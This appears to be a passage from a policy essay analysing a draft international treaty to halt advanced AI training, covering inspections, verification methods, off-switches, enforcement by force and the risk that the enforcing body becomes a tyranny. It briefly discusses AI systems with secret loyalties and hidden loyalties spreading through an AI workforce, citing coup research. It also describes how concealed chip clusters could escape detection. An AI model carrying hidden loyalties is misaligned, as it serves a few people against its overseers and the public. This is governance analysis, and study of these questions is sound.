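Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on practical grounds. No agreement would work without the two countries that lead in AI, and a small council can react quickly. The two countries' rivalry would also provide a check, because an American company could not start a medium-sized training run in Texas until a Chinese inspector approved it.

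Other members would have little say. They could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years, and join the Council's discussions if invited. The Council could change their obligations without their consent.

The draft contains protections against abuse. Inspectors may not take data out of a training facility, and no country has to accept more than 20 short-notice inspections a year. Whistleblowers would get asylum and protection from retaliation. If the head of the Technical Body changed a limit in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

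However, most of these rules restrain the staff rather than the Council. The Council could dismiss the head of the Technical Body without giving a reason, and the chemical weapons agency lost its first Director-General through the same weakness. The Technical Body also could not withhold any information from the US or China. After the spying in Iraq, UNMOVIC had the opposite rule, accepting intelligence from governments but giving them none in return.

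### From a suspicion to an air strike

Suppose Indonesia has joined the treaty, and American satellites photograph a warehouse there with enough cooling equipment for 10,000 AI chips. The US suspects a secret training run and asks Indonesia about it. Indonesia would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If it said the warehouse was a cryptocurrency mine, the US could ask for an inspection, and Indonesia would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval.

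If China vetoed the inspection, the US could still use sabotage or military force. The draft lets any member do so on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and it presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits has that aim. Force is meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The US would have to explain its target publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would then review the strike but could not condemn it without American agreement, because the draft does not require a member to abstain when its own conduct is under review.

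Now suppose the warehouse is in Nevada and Indonesia suspects cheating. The US could veto the inspection. Indonesia would have the same legal right to use force, but that right would be worthless against the United States.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adapts a useful test from research on military coups. Dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering from an abuse. Under the draft, the US or China, acting alone, could block an inspection, a finding against itself, a technical rule or an amendment. Either could also veto action by the UN Security Council. The remaining checks on each would be the other's intelligence service and willingness to retaliate. Smaller states would lose even that protection if the two governments agreed to ignore each other's violations.

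### Six ways to check, and who might run them

The draft relies on several kinds of evidence so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for which Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, groups the options into six approaches, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. The study leaves open which organisations should carry them out, so the last column below shows only one possible division of the work.

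| Approach | How it would expose cheating | Main weakness | Possible operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it has done | Security flaws that may be impossible to repair | Chip maker, under outside audit |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | International body |
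| Power and other sensors | Inspectors check whether declared jobs explain all the power used, and rerun parts of them | Imprecise | A second technical body |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Independent office |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent stories | Some people lie well | Office staffed from neutral countries |
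| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected sites | Others cannot easily check the evidence | Several governments |

Rerunning a declared job means handling a company's model and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a small computing centre that neither side fully controls. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers inside, while the inspected country would guard the outer room and limit what information could leave. This would assure the inspectors that nobody had rigged the test and the country that nobody had stolen the model.

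A simple calculation shows how far separate operators would help. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of exposing a particular violation, and each operator has a 10% chance of being captured, in which case its methods reveal nothing. With two independent operators running three methods each:

chance of detection = 1 − [1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5³)]² ≈ 95.5%

| Number of operators | Methods run by each | Chance of detection |
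|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 88.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 96.6% |
| 6 | 1 | 97.2% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a second operator. Six would be expensive, and secrets could leak from any of them.

The operators would also have to be independent in practice. A government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Few countries have intelligence services that could find a secret data centre in China. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states might trust the US and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other, but this works only while they remain rivals.

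Overlapping methods also create more chances of a false accusation. If each of the six methods wrongly accused an innocent state 2% of the time, and one accusation were enough for a penalty, the state would face an 11% chance of wrongful punishment. Requiring two accusations would reduce this to about 0.6%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real cheat from 98% to 89%, even if every operator were honest. Having separate operators protects well against one that hides a violation, but it protects against one that invents a violation only if a second operator must agree before anyone acts. These safeguards don't help if one body can switch off the chips without presenting evidence.

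### How much searching the limits would require

All six approaches work best on data centres inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less hardware.

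Satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner hasn't tried to hide it, because a site that size needs distinctive cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If an owner actively hides a site, outsiders cannot rule out its existence even if it has 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public information links 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, but that would still leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

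A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's ceiling in about 28 hours:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours

The draft estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just under six years, 16 chips could do work that needs 10,000 today. This is the draft's main reason for restricting research as well as hardware.

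A lower limit also requires more intrusive policing. Sixteen H100s are about as much as a well-funded university laboratory has. To find clusters that small, governments would need sales records, electricity data, informants and powers to search ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues chose to study only activity that uses thousands of chips for months, partly because this leaves less room for government overreach.

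The technology is not ready even for the larger sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious work. They would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. The MIRI draft would start sooner by keeping inspectors permanently on site and switching off any chips whose use they could not verify.

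### How the enforcer could become the threat

The argument against a strong treaty body can accept that superintelligence is dangerous. It goes as follows:

1. A limit on computing has little effect unless someone can find violators and stop them.
2. Whoever can stop them has power over other people's computing.
3. That power grows as AI takes over more economic and military work.
4. An enforcer strong enough to stop any cheat could therefore coerce states that have not cheated.
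5. If no one else is strong enough to stop the enforcer, it may become a greater danger than the cheats.

The growth of this power is easy to underestimate because it needs no change in the treaty. Suppose a country produces $2 trillion a year, and AI on chips with expiring licences does 2% of the work. Refusing to renew the licences for a week would cost about:

$2 trillion × 2% ÷ 52 ≈ $0.8 billion

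If AI did 30% of the work, the same refusal would cost about $11.5 billion, not counting losses at other businesses that had to stop as a result. If the chips were also used to plan military supplies or guide air defences, the threat of a shutdown might decide the outcome of a war before it began.

The argument assumes too strong a link between catching cheats and controlling chips. Governments already punish each other with sanctions, export bans and force, and a treaty could rely on those. But designers often want control over the chips as well, and six of the eight plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include kill switches or expiring licences.

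A treaty body could also help someone seize power inside a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could take over a state with AI that surpasses human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains that even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI workers loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. Other AI systems could have secret loyalties, or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

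Automation would also weaken the checks on the treaty body. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people at OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 at Google credited for Gemini, any of whom could have reported a violation. If a dozen people and thousands of AI agents could do the same work, whistleblowing and interviews would become much less reliable at the same time as a secret project became more useful to a plotter.

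### Watching without an off-switch

The simplest safeguard is to let the operator see what chips do but give it no way to stop them. In Baker and colleagues' milder form of licensing, a few of the owner's chips would approve license renewals, and inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. The owner would keep spares in guarded places in case someone sabotaged the approving chips.

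This takes away the operator's quietest and fastest weapon. It would not stop a state that broke the limits openly and accepted the consequences. Other governments would have to impose sanctions or threaten force, and a state with 10,000 chips might finish a forbidden run before they agreed on a response.

Removing the off-switch also would not end the power to halt computing while the draft's other rules remained. The draft gathers chips into known facilities partly because other states could then disable them more easily. A government with bombers and a register of those facilities could bomb them instead of using an off-switch. But bombing is public and expensive and can start a war, so a government is much less likely to use it to win a trade dispute. Removing the off-switch is therefore a real safeguard against governments halting computing for that purpose.

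### Leaving enforcement to separate states

Governments could share one inspectorate and each decide how to respond to its findings, much as states in the nuclear system punish violations that the IAEA reports. This would not require a global enforcement body, and a government that doubted the evidence could refuse to take part in enforcement. Each country could also prosecute violations on its own territory, as it would for banned research under the draft.

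This would restrain a corrupt inspectorate much better than it would restrain the United States or China. As the Indonesian example shows, a state gains little from an equal legal right to punish if it lacks the means to do so. A strong state could also act on weak evidence before anyone had tested it. And a state might ignore violations by an ally, which would give its rivals less reason to keep their own promises.

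Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of verification technology for enforcement. A treaty could likewise require an inspection panel and several governments with no stake in the case to approve any use of force. A false alarm would then be less likely to lead to bombing. These approvals would cause delay, which the draft warns is dangerous because AI development could outrun the procedure. In most cases there would probably be time for a panel to meet for two or three days, and the treaty could keep a narrower rule for emergencies.

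### No exemptions, even for the enforcer

An unequally enforced limit could be worse than none. If one government secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations while everyone else had to stop at 10²⁴, no competitor could catch up without breaking the treaty. The secret project would gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, and the treaty body would protect the project's lead by enforcing the limit on everyone else.

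The draft applies the same training limits to the US and China, which is an important strength. But it gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and would rely more on automated checks there. This is meant to reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may have large clusters unrelated to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that treating sites differently could look unfair. The sites with the least human inspection would also be run by some of the officials whom Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to stage a coup.

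Harack and colleagues start from the stricter assumption that a future treaty might have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI, so verification must work without exposing secrets. The jointly guarded computing centre would let inspectors learn whether a military model broke a limit without seeing what it was for. Until such methods are ready, governments would have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and leaving their rivals in doubt about compliance.

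The treaty body needs the same rule for its own computers. Under the draft, it could test other people's models and authorise training runs above the ceiling. If it kept copies of those models, its staff could gain access to more kinds of advanced AI than any single company has. Auditors from several countries should be able to inspect its computers, and someone other than the Director-General should approve any large training run on them.

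### Expiry dates

The draft treaty has no end date. Suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a record of solving safety problems over many years, but no court or deadline would force the Council to consider them. Because every amendment needs consensus, the US or China could keep the treaty unchanged indefinitely. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

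An expiry date would reverse that advantage, since a government that wanted the powers to continue would have to win support for renewing them. It would also make a long halt fragile. Suppose the halt must last 30 years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. Renewing it every three years takes nine successful votes:

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

If it is renewed every ten years, it needs only two renewals to last the full 30 years, and the chance of that rises to 81%. States might also prepare to race as each renewal deadline approached.

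Putting expiry dates on the enforcer's powers would be safer than putting them on the training limits. The authority to use off-switches could end after three years unless a large majority of all members renewed it, while the ban on large training runs continued. Similarly, the body could be required to delete old entries from the register unless members voted to keep them. The 30-day limit on emergency changes to the rules already works this way. Chips would also have to stop accepting the operator's key when the operator's legal power ended.

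### Power can also concentrate without a treaty

Scher and colleagues reply that their plan carries less risk of tyranny than leaving AI companies to compete. They argue that if a company built superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with one to ten people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a less extreme scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it for their own ends. According to Davidson and colleagues, as summarized in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a few compromised systems could pass a hidden loyalty on to an entire AI workforce.

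This is a strong answer to anyone who assumes that competition spreads power, because one company may win a race that several started. But the comparison leaves out the danger that companies would still pose under the treaty. The treaty would leave existing models in use and most large data centres in private hands, and it would not give other countries or companies access to those models. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, want AI projects to share their best systems with several parties, check them for secret loyalties, and accept more government oversight. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A cap on computing does not provide these measures, though a treaty could include them.

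The draft could also preserve today's ranking of countries and companies. Companies with models trained before the ban could keep selling them, while a new competitor could not legally train one on the same scale. This is close to what Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. A country without advanced chip factories would need approval from both the US and China to import the machines for one. If it left the treaty, it would lose its large AI clusters.

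The leaders would give up a lot too, since they could no longer train their best models, and Scher and colleagues accept that the US would lose its technological lead. Countries that joined would be allowed to own chips and use safe AI. Some restrictions on newcomers are hard to avoid if every large training run is dangerous. But the treaty could prevent superintelligence and still give the other members a vote on amendments and on the chief inspector. The Council could keep a fast procedure for emergencies and require their consent for permanent changes.

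### When stronger enforcement is worth the risk

People who most fear weak enforcement can point out that a tyranny might one day fall, but extinction is permanent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a global halt. If they are right about the danger, a treaty that a determined state could evade might be worse than it looks, because careful countries would stop while the least careful one continued.

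That comparison supports having a treaty, but it does not settle how much power the treaty body should have. An off-switch has to justify itself against the same treaty with inspections and sanctions but no off-switch. It is worth adding if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe > rise in the chance of tyranny × harm of tyranny

Suppose an off-switch cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and raised the chance of a lasting tyranny by three. It would be worth having only if the catastrophe were more than three times as bad as the tyranny. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be extinction could easily accept that. If the off-switch cut the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth of a point and added the same risk of tyranny, the catastrophe would have to be more than 30 times as bad.

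Off-switches would probably bring little benefit at first, because a cheat would choose old, hidden chips that don't have them. Licences would stop more cheats as old chips wore out, but by then a wrongful shutdown would also do more damage, because more of each country's economy would run on the new chips. A treaty could therefore begin with inspections and no remote control, and let all its members vote later on whether to add off-switches.
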